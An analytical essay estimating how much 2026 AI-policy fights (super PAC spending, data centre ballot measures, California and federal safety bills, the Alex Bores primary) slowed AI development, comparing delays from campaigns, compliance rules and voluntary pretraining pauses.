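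Suppose lobbying added $100 million to the $180 million in gifts and Meta's $65 million, with no overlap. If all $345 million had come out of AI development, and progress had slowed in proportion, the delay would have been only about four hours.

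## Whether political fights slow AI by other routes

A political fight can also slow AI development without taking money from it. It can distract the people who run AI companies, stop the companies from building data centres, make it more expensive for them to borrow, or lead to investigations and laws. In 2026 the largest of these effects probably came from opposition to data centres, though AI safety groups did little to cause that opposition.

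### Leaders' attention

Greg Brockman's retreat from the super PAC Leading the Future is the clearest sign that election spending can distract an AI company. Stan reports that in June 2026 he wrote to OpenAI's staff that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company. Employees had criticised his donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Ten days before his message, OpenAI said publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC.

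The distraction seems to have come more from an argument among colleagues about a donation than from any time Brockman spent on campaigns. It is hard to tell how much work OpenAI lost. If a dispute like this took a tenth of the senior leaders' time for 90 days, and that slowed research by 1%, the company would lose just under a day of research. The loss could be smaller, because researchers can run most experiments without the president's help. It could be larger if the argument made good researchers leave, but they would probably go to another AI company.

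Deterring opponents ends the diversion, because those who give up also stop spending. Brockman kept his second $25 million. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This should please people who want to win elections but disappoint those who want AI donors to keep spending.

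The safety side probably gained from Brockman's retreat. If 1% of the $25 million would otherwise have gone into building AI, a second gift would have taken $250,000 from AI development. Suppose the gift would also have paid for advertisements that safety groups needed $10 million to counter. Those groups should have wanted him to give the money only if each dollar taken from AI development was worth at least $40 to them.

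The industry may stay in politics despite Altman's remark. A company that thinks election advertisements don't work can hire more lobbyists, who attract less attention.

### Data centres

The 41 ballot measures on data centres in November 2026 were all local and came from ten states, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They included bans, temporary halts to construction and limits on where developers may build, according to Williams's *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (2026). In some places, voters turned down proposals that would have helped developers.

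A local ban covers only one town or county, so a developer who loses there can try the next one, though that may take months and mean worse access to power. A temporary halt only postpones the decision. The number of measures also doesn't show how much computing capacity they affect, because one ban might stop an enormous project while another might cover land that no developer wanted. News reports of the results gave the number of votes and towns but didn't say how many megawatts were affected.

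State elections may matter more than the local measures. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas elected Gina Hinojosa as governor after she called for a halt to new data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat in the same election, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. Good Jobs First, a research group, projects that the exemption will cost Texas close to $3.3 billion, about forty times what AI super PACs spent on congressional races.

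Unlike a political donation, a sales tax makes each additional data centre more expensive, which gives companies a reason to build fewer. But a US senator can't change Texas tax law, and a company could build its data centres in a state that still exempts them from the tax.

Within two days of the elections, financial analysts had estimated the effect on data centre construction. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology companies, expects developers to drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States. He thinks up to 20% could face a much longer approval process. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports the bank UBS's estimate that construction pauses could put about 30% of the capacity due in 2028 at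 risk, though capacity "at risk" may still open on time.

Even so, losses on this scale would slow AI far more than election spending did. Suppose the country has 100 units of computing capacity at the end of 2027, and developers plan to add 40 in 2028. If they lose 30% of the addition, they end the year with 128 units instead of 140, which is about 9% less. If better software keeps cutting the compute that developers need about sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would make up for the missing capacity in:

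ln(140 ÷ 128) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 0.05 years

That is a delay of about 18 days, compared with 56 minutes in the most generous estimate for the super PACs' spending. If developers lost only a third of the capacity at risk, the delay would be about six days. It would be longer if researchers with fewer chips also discovered better software more slowly.

Companies could avoid some of the delay by building data centres abroad. Oreskovic reports that Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said the day after the election that building in the United States would be harder and that every large cloud company was now considering other countries. For someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely, moving construction abroad could be worse than no change, because American officials might find it harder to inspect overseas data centres or keep them secure.

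During a shortage, companies could also give their most advanced work a larger share of their chips and leave fewer for customers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes this point about a different cause of delay, the longer time it takes to build larger computing clusters. Even if total capacity grew more slowly, leading companies might increase their training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years. A shortage in 2028 might therefore not slow training runs until 2029 or 2030, although it could slow experiments sooner.

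That may be too late for the people who are most worried. Paul Christiano has warned of an AI takeover within the next three years. If dangerous systems arrive in 2027, stopping a data centre from opening in 2028 won't delay them.

### Who caused the votes

Most of the opposition to data centres had little to do with fear of an AI catastrophe. Voters worried about electricity costs, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about utility bills and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers had already waged for years. Ruddock quotes Matthew Rodriguez, a community organiser in El Paso, who says rural Texans resented officials for closing schools to save money while giving billions to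 data centres.

Safety groups may have helped indirectly by keeping AI in the news, but so did the industry. Stan reports that in South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and went on to beat her. Graham had been heavily backed by Leading the Future's network, according to Stan.

The voters' opposition was also so widespread that safety groups can take little credit for the results. A campaign that adds two percentage points to a measure that would have won by 30 anyway doesn't change the outcome. A safety group caused delay only if it helped pass a measure that would otherwise have failed, or helped put one on the ballot that wouldn't otherwise have been there. The second is more plausible, since Betz reports that the restrictions passed overwhelmingly, but safety groups spent their campaign money mostly on candidates.

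If safety groups caused 1% of an 18-day delay, they gained a little over four hours. The 1% is only an illustration, but even that small share gives a delay longer than 56 minutes. A donor who wanted only delay might therefore do better to fund local opposition to data centres than candidates for Congress.

Such an alliance could easily break down, though. A developer can pay for its own power supply, which would satisfy neighbours who worry about their electricity bills, and still build the data centre.

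### The cost of capital

Politics can also slow AI by making investors more cautious. On November 5, two days after the election, the Nasdaq 100 index was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in market value. Reuters reports that investors feared the Democrats' victory would delay the construction of data centres.

When a company's share price falls, it has to sell more shares to raise the same amount of money. Nervous lenders also charge higher interest. Both make new projects more expensive, so companies may build less. Suppose a company wants to borrow $10 billion for a data centre that would earn $900 million a year after its other costs. The company would make a profit if it paid 8% interest, or $800 million a year, but would lose money at 10%, or $1 billion a year.

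The sell-off hurt the companies that depend most on borrowing. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, fell 12% and 15%, while Amazon fell 2.5% and Alphabet 2%. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default rose to a record. Reuters also reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects that smaller companies were building, which suggests that large customers were becoming more careful.

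Politics explains only part of the fall. American interest rates had risen late in the summer, and investors doubted that AI would earn back what companies were spending on it. *Stock Market Bloodbath Spikes Fears of AI Bubble Bursting* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how AI shares were already falling sharply on October 30, before any votes were counted. The industry's own warnings may also have unsettled the market. In September the Nasdaq Composite fell 147 points after AI executives called for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*.

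The timing also leaves it unclear whether the election caused the November fall, and any explanation of a single day's trading is partly a guess. Oreskovic writes that shares rallied the day after the vote and fell only the next day. Reuters describes two days of falls in technology shares.

There is also little sign that safety donors' money gave Democrats control of Congress, the result that frightened investors. Their main network backed candidates from both parties.

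Shareholders bear most of the loss from a $2 trillion fall in market value, so companies don't have $2 trillion less to spend. Ives still expects the large technology companies to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, but he now thinks growth in that spending will peak that year, rather than in 2028 or 2029 as he previously expected. As with the missing data centres, most of the slowdown would come later.

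### Investigations

An investigation can take up the time of people a company can't easily replace. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

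The time spent responding to the investigation probably matters little. If 20 executives each spent two weeks preparing documents and testimony, Anthropic would lose 40 weeks of work, less than one employee does in a year. The company also said the investigation could change how it designs its models. Such a change could cause a much longer delay if engineers had to rebuild a safeguard before every release. But an order about privacy or advertising might not affect the company's most advanced research.

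Campaign spending probably didn't cause the FTC's investigation, which began in the summer under powers the agency already had. The agency's questions about safety incidents suggest that the companies' own conduct prompted it. Other legal action has even less to do with extinction. Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, using an approach from New Mexico's case against Meta.

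Elections could slow AI by leading to more investigations. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after the Democrats won control of Congress, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". The majority party leads congressional committees and can use them to demand documents and testimony, so safety groups can cause delay this way only if candidates they back win.

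### What a safety rule costs

People disagree about how much safety laws slow the companies that obey them. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Strange Loop Canon's reply to Scott Alexander, summarises Alexander's view that the safety rules under discussion in the United States would add at most 1% to 2% to the cost of training. Testing a model might cost about $25 million and a large training run $25 billion, so testing alone would add only 0.1%, leaving most of the 1% to 2% for other compliance work.

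The blogger replies that this compares the wrong things, because people who check a company's work also make everyone else wait. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but the blogger thinks it slows the business by much more than that. The blogger also suspects that some of the most sought-after young researchers would avoid a company with more compliance work.

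The evidence for these claims is thin. We can't observe how fast Facebook would move with fewer lawyers, and the blogger accepts that the lawyers also prevent costly mistakes. One reader with many friends in AI research replied that nearly all of them want to build AI responsibly, and that many have moved to Anthropic. Safety rules might make a company more attractive to them.

The two views imply very different delays. If a company diverts 2% of its resources to compliance and its progress slows by 1%, it falls less than four days behind over a year. If a rule makes a project wait a week for approval four times a year, the project could finish four weeks late, even if the approvals cost almost nothing.

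Whether a rule slows AI depends largely on what it requires. A company can write and publish a safety report while its research continues, so the disclosure rules that Anthropic and Public First support might cost little more than the salaries of the staff who write the reports. A rule that forbids a company to start training until it has fixed its security would delay training.

The dispute is awkward for safety advocates. Alexander's low estimate can help them reassure legislators who fear that safety rules would help China overtake the United States, but advocates who want a law in order to slow AI have to hope that his critic is right. A group can't honestly tell legislators that a law will barely slow AI companies while telling its donors that it will slow them a lot.

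### How much of a delay carries through

Even when a company postpones an important project, AI progress may slow by much less than the length of the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

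The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect and got a much smaller figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Taken at face value, the modelled delay is about 6% of the six-week postponement. At the same proportion, a political fight that held up one company's pretraining by a day would delay dangerous capabilities by less than an hour and a half.

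Postponing the training run by six weeks does little to slow AI progress because the rest of the company keeps working. Researchers can use the time to find better training methods and test them on smaller models. They can also continue post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned from the main body of data. When the postponed run begins in January, it can use what they have discovered since November.

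In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this store of unused progress an overhang. A company that has built one up can improve very quickly once it resumes. They also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into an AI that matches the best human researchers. If so, delaying pretraining might not delay the most dangerous step.

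It is uncertain how fully a company catches up after a pause. *Cruxes for overhang* considers two possibilities. The company may resume at its old rate and so stay behind, or it may return to where it would have been without the pause. The paper concludes that the outcome is somewhere between the two but doesn't give a figure.

It is unclear how much Anthropic's six-week postponement slows the company. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway, in which case the delay would be close to zero. Another reader noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could slow it more than the postponement does. Amodei says the company acted on its own initiative, so the case is useful for judging what a delay achieves,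 but it isn't evidence that political pressure can produce one.

With some kinds of delay, much more of the lost time carries over to later AI progress. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. A wait like this slows the AI systems that help build the next one, and it applies again to each new model, so the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, while Lifland looked at earlier milestones.

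| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | AI does all AI research | About 2 months |
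| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent of one another. For the longer wait, Lifland also makes the generous assumption that it begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Companies can keep using the previous model for research, and it is usually only slightly worse, which limits the delays.

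Stronger rules could slow AI more. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* begins with a temporary ban on improving the most advanced models, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models. Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that this probably requires an agreement with China.

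The safety side would have to win political fights to impose rules like these on every company. But even a slightly better chance of winning could delay AI more than all the money a fight diverts. If a law would delay superintelligence by 126 days, raising its chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points adds three hours of delay on average, more than three times the 56 minutes estimated for all the AI super PACs' spending on Congress.

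## What lost fights have left behind

A better chance of passing a law can be worth more than all the money a fight diverts, so it matters whether a defeat makes the next win more or less likely. Safety advocates lost a congressional race in Oregon in 2022, a California bill in 2024 and a congressional race in Manhattan in 2026. What followed the defeat is clearest in California, where a weaker version of the bill became law a year later.

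### Carrick Flynn's campaign in Oregon

Flynn had helped found a research group on AI governance, but he campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. He came second of nine candidates in the Democratic primary, far behind Andrea Salinas, despite much heavier outside spending on his behalf.

Flynn seems to have lost for mostly local reasons. Salinas was in her third term in the state legislature, while Flynn had moved back to Oregon in 2020 and had voted in only 2 of the previous 30 elections. Because Sam Bankman-Fried's money supported Flynn, opponents could call him the crypto industry's candidate, though Flynn seems to have had little interest in crypto. Viewers often saw three advertisements for Flynn in an hour of television, and some still asked local party officials what he had done. One of those officials estimated that the effort had cost $1,200 for each vote Flynn received.

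Some of Flynn's supporters thought the lessons might be worth more than the money. They concluded that he would probably have won if he had first held local office. Alex Bores's race partly tests that conclusion, since he had served in the New York State Assembly for three years and written a well-known law. Bores received about 90% as many votes as the winner, while Flynn received about 50%. This fits the supporters' conclusion, but the two districts have little in common.

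Flynn's losing campaign hurt the effective altruism movement's reputation less than some people had feared. His opponents mostly attacked crypto and outside money instead. But the movement got off to a worse start with Salinas, the new member of Congress, because the super PAC behind Flynn had run attack ads late in the race. The same local official thought the donors could have done more for pandemic prevention by approaching Salinas.

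We can't tell whether the donors would have done better next time, because Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange collapsed six months after Flynn's primary and ended his political giving.

### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Rogelberg reports that Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying it was too broad and could stifle innovation.

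Nobody can compare what the two sides spent on this fight, because companies that lobby in California report their total spending and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also asked a group of experts to advise the state on AI. Their report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, put much of this into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

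SB 53 requires much less of companies. They have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law does little to ensure that the plans are good. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's xAI complies with the law by publishing a plan that describes its practices only in general terms.

The modest version spread to other states, though. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that also requires outside audits. Bullock says the disclosure rules in all three states are substantially identical, and that a June 2026 federal draft copied parts of SB 53 almost word for word.

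It is unclear how much credit SB 1047's supporters deserve for SB 53. The link between the two bills is unusually clear, since the veto led directly to the expert report and the report shaped SB 53. But supporters might have won a disclosure law in 2024 if they had asked for one then. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. Supporters of SB 1047 could reply that SB 53 looked modest only because legislators had already seen something stronger, and the events fit either explanation.

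The successor to SB 1047 is worth less than it first appears to someone who wants to slow AI, because it left out the parts of SB 1047 that might have delayed a dangerous model. Success also attracted an opponent, Leading the Future, if Adam Kovacevich is right that Anthropic's support for state laws led to the group's creation.

### The fight over Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future promised to keep Bores out of Congress in retaliation for his work on the RAISE Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), the group's Democratic arm, Think Big, had spent $1.1 million attacking him by mid-February, when Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, entered the race with $450,000.

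Both sides soon said their advertisements were working. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that each gave the publication a poll to support its claim, and that the two polls had starkly different results. A campaign's own poll is poor evidence because the campaign can choose whether to release it.

Micah Lasher won the primary on June 23 with 39% of the vote. Bores received about 35%, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third.

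Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, told Axios that the backlash against Leading the Future had lifted Bores from single digits to within a few thousand votes of a seat. That is about right, since a gap of four percentage points is 3,600 votes if 90,000 people voted, as Eric Neyman had expected.

The cause of Bores's rise is harder to establish. He also had millions of dollars of supportive advertising, and a little-known candidate often gains support as voters learn who is running. On the day Bores announced his candidacy, Neyman already gave him a two-in-three chance of finishing in the top two, although Neyman expected the industry to attack him. So the attacks probably helped Bores, but they don't explain the whole rise.

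### What each side spent on the race

Published totals for spending on Bores's behalf range from $12 million to $19 million, mainly because they cover different groups. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed three committees supporting him in early June. Only one, Jobs and Democracy, belonged to Public First. Another, Dream NYC, began with a large gift from an Anthropic employee. Chris Larsen created the third, You Can Push Back. He co-founded Ripple, which had been one of Fairshake's largest donors.

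Sledge, working from FEC records, found that the two main networks together spent $21.3 million on the race. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending at just over $8.1 million, which would put Public First's at about $13.2 million. Politico puts Public First's spending at about $12 million, and Stan puts it at about $15 million. Rogelberg's $19 million includes Public First and every allied group, so Larsen's committee and the others probably spent between $4 million and $7 million.

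Repeated entries may explain some of the remaining difference. Citation Needed lists three digital advertising purchases by Jobs and Democracy on June 15, each for $294,142. If the committee reported one purchase three times, adding up every line would overstate its spending by about $588,000.

The exchange ratio should use the $19 million total, because it covers the whole safety side. Dividing Leading the Future's $8.1 million by that total gives about 0.43. Counting only Public First's money would give between 0.5 and 0.7.

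The ratio was much higher early in the race:

| Date | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $1.1 million | $450,000 | 2.4 |
| March | about $1.95 million | about $600,000 | 3.2 |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million | 0.76 |
| Final | $8.1 million | about $19 million | 0.43 |

In March, the race looked like a success for anyone who wanted to make the industry outspend the safety side, but by June it no longer looked like one.

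Much of the money from Public First's network also arrived late. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that the industry had spent $6.5 million by June 8, about four fifths of its final total. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows only $3.9 million by June 5. If the rest of Public First's network had spent little by then, the network spent about 70% of its money in the last 18 days, when most voters had already heard of the candidates.

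These last millions can't have bought many votes. At Neyman's guess of $300 a vote, $19 million would buy 63,000 votes. If 90,000 people voted, that is about twice as many as Bores received.

Even 0.43 probably overstates how much industry spending the safety side provoked. Leading the Future chose its target and spent its first $1.1 million before Public First spent anything on the race, so Public First's advertising can't have provoked that spending. If the industry would have spent $3 million against Bores even with nobody defending him, the safety side's $19 million provoked only $5.1 million, a ratio of 0.27.

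On the other hand, not all of the $19 million would otherwise have funded safety research. Larsen's money probably wouldn't have gone to an AI safety charity. Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign, but much less. By early June, those at Anthropic had given $186,000 and those at OpenAI $57,500, according to Transformer.

### Whether the defeat was a strategic victory

Brad Carson's claim that the loss was a "strategic victory" rests partly on fundraising. He told Politico that the race had shown the strength of the safety movement's donors. Public First Action raised about $20 million in the last ten days of June, which included the primary. That is slightly more than the whole safety side had spent on Bores. Axios reported that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million, so the June money came from other donors.

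Some of the money might have arrived whatever happened in Manhattan, because June 30 is also a reporting deadline for many political committees and fundraisers usually press donors to give before it. If a losing campaign can nonetheless recover its cost in ten days, a similar fight may be worth having. Many early donors disliked the result, however, and Leicht writes that they felt their money was making campaign staff rich and advertisements expensive.

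Carson has better evidence that Leading the Future became less frightening. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate on the same scale. Its spokespeople said almost nothing about Bores's defeat. Kelsey Piper had already called the strategy a spectacular failure the day before the vote.

Carson also said that pressure from Public First's super PACs had made OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI's employees were complaining about Leading the Future at the same time, which may have mattered more. Bullock dates a wider change in the political climate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability alarmed officials in the Trump administration. After months of dismissing such risks, the administration began to consider mandatory reviews of new models. A congressional primary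 is a much less likely cause of that change than the Mythos announcement.

Leicht reports that congressional leaders told members to avoid AI, which is evidence of how unpleasant the subject has become. That does not directly contradict Carson, whose evidence is about how frightening the industry is. A legislator can stop fearing Leading the Future and still decide to avoid a subject that attracts $27 million to one primary.

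The seat may have been a small loss. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a halt to data centre construction. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested after the vote that Leading the Future should perhaps have backed Bores. Someone who wants above all to slow AI could prefer Lasher, although a new member of the House has little power to stop construction.

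Lasher owes the safety groups nothing, however, because they spent heavily to elect someone else, as they had in Oregon. They now have to work with him, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you".

### The November results

Stan reports that Leading the Future spent mostly in safe seats that autumn. Its largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost.

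Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But it was a good year for Democrats, and most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. Supporting AI safeguards doesn't seem to have protected the Republicans Public First backed.

OpenAI's leaders had also backed away from AI election spending before these defeats. Leading the Future therefore started to lose support after a race in which the candidate it opposed lost. Bad publicity and angry employees seem to have hurt it more than losing elections did.

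Win rates are a poor guide to either network's influence. By April, the industry's groups had won nearly all the races they had entered (Shaw 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor*). But Kovacevich points out that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win. Citation Needed's *New York* shows Think Big spending $1.1 million on Ritchie Torres and $290,000 on Yvette Clarke, both already in Congress.

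Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and 10 who each have a 30% chance. It should expect to win about 42 of the 50 races, or 84%, even if its advertisements don't change any votes. If it drops the 10 difficult races, its expected win rate rises to 97%, though it still has no influence on who sits in Congress.

Comparing the results of close races with forecasts made before the money arrived would be more useful. But 2026 had too few close races to learn much this way, and the swing to the Democrats affected nearly all of them.

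### The safety groups' fight over a federal law

During the Bores race, safety groups were also fighting a Democrat who agreed with them about much of AI policy, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. In early June, she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the main state safety rules into federal law and, in exchange, barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

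Under the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a developer of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, such as a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people. Violations could have cost $1 million a day. Bullock adds that independent auditors would have checked the plans. The draft also set aside $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that would have overseen the auditors.

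The argument was mostly about how much power the states would lose. The draft spared state laws on how people use AI but preempted any law "specifically regulating" AI development. Bullock noted that no existing preemption law uses that phrase, and thought a court would probably apply it to more than the safety laws the draft was replacing. He considered the draft harmful as written, but thought most of the AI safety community would support a narrower version or at least stay neutral.

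Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that Carson also leads, began its campaign before the draft appeared. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* describes a petition with more than 4,000 signatures and a letter from over 40 organisations. The group then bought advertisements in Trahan's district. According to *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle*, one played "Amazing Grace" over headlines connecting chatbots with suicide and a school shooting. Another accused her of siding with "AI oligarchs" against civil rights.

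Opposition soon spread beyond the safety groups. State Senator Michael Moore and a Republican colleague worked with Carson's group to organise a letter against preemption, and state legislators from 42 states signed it, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Moore's office. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that disability advocates and local progressive groups also wrote to Trahan.

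Trahan told Keller that the draft made the toughest state laws national and that states could help enforce them. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out that the federal government could have frozen any state's lawsuit by filing its own.

Keller thought that because Trahan faced only token opposition for re-election, the advertisements could do little except alienate an ally or warn others against working with Republicans. Leicht worried that the campaign had scared away possible co-sponsors, though he thought the draft would probably never have passed anyway.

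Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption and stronger auditing. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists the same six sponsors as the June draft. The campaign therefore hadn't driven away any of the original sponsors, although nobody can count the members who might have joined without it.

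Several critics changed their minds. *What They're Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Leicht thought it was worth trying to pass, and Calvin called it "meaningfully better" than the draft. The office chose friendly comments, but all three men had reasons to be candid, and Bullock and Calvin also mentioned remaining problems.

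Carson was less satisfied. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he objected that state laws would lapse at once, while the federal auditing system would take years to set up. The bill overrode fewer state laws than the draft, but it also dropped the three-year limit on preemption, which made the override permanent.

Congress was slow to act on any of this. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

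By early December, the proposals had become much stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
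| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and lets CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what people with a high p(doom) want, because CAISI could use it to stop companies from fully automating AI research. However, most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

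These proposals are weak evidence against the idea that the Bores race frightened politicians away from AI. The few members who write AI bills are the ones who care most about the subject, so the bills don't show how many others decided to keep quiet.

Safety groups can fairly claim some credit for the July changes, which followed their campaign and came well before the election. Trahan's office said it had narrowed the preemption in response to feedback. Whether the groups deserve credit for the December version is less clear. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's summary of the updated bill on November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won control of Congress, which gave them less reason to offer Republicans a concession on state laws.

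The change may also have lost the bill some Republican support. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Suppose the July bill had a 20% chance of becoming law and would have been worth 50 units to the safety side. If the new one is worth 80 but has only a 10% chance, the expected value falls from 10 to 8. At a 15% chance, it rises to 12. The fight against preemption therefore helped the safety side only if the bill can pass without much of the Republican support that preemption was meant to attract.

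## Whether a high estimate of doom changes the answer

A high p(doom) makes a political fight more valuable, but also every other way of reducing the risk. Suppose one donor puts the risk at 10% and another puts it at 90%. Both think that $10 million of safety research would remove a hundredth of the risk and that a $10 million campaign would remove half as much. The first donor expects research to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and the campaign to lower it by 0.05. For the second donor, the figures are 0.9 and 0.45. Both should choose research, although the second has nine times as much reason to give.

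Pessimism does affect how much people give. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 90% might give away most of their savings, and if the best research groups can't use it all, a political campaign to slow AI could be the next best choice.

A higher p(doom) can make all of this work look less useful when the estimate is already near certainty. Suppose a project improves humanity's odds of survival by a tenth. The chance of survival rises from 50% to 52.4% for someone with a p(doom) of 50%, but only from 1% to 1.1% for someone at 99%. The second increase is smaller because someone at 99% thinks so many things have to go right that fixing one of them will rarely prevent catastrophe.

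Eric Neyman's estimates don't suggest that fear of an AI takeover favours donating to election campaigns, either. He estimated that donating to Alex Bores had a smaller advantage over donating to AI safety charities for donors who care only about preventing a takeover than for other donors.

### Why a pessimist might still choose politics

People with a high p(doom) often hold other beliefs that do change the ranking. Many expect technical research to fail. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. If the second donor agrees with them and thinks research would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the campaign becomes five times better than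 research.

But that donor needs a campaign that could lead to a ban, and neither AI network is running one. Someone who thinks only a ban would work should discount the election of a candidate who supports disclosure rules almost as heavily as a research grant.

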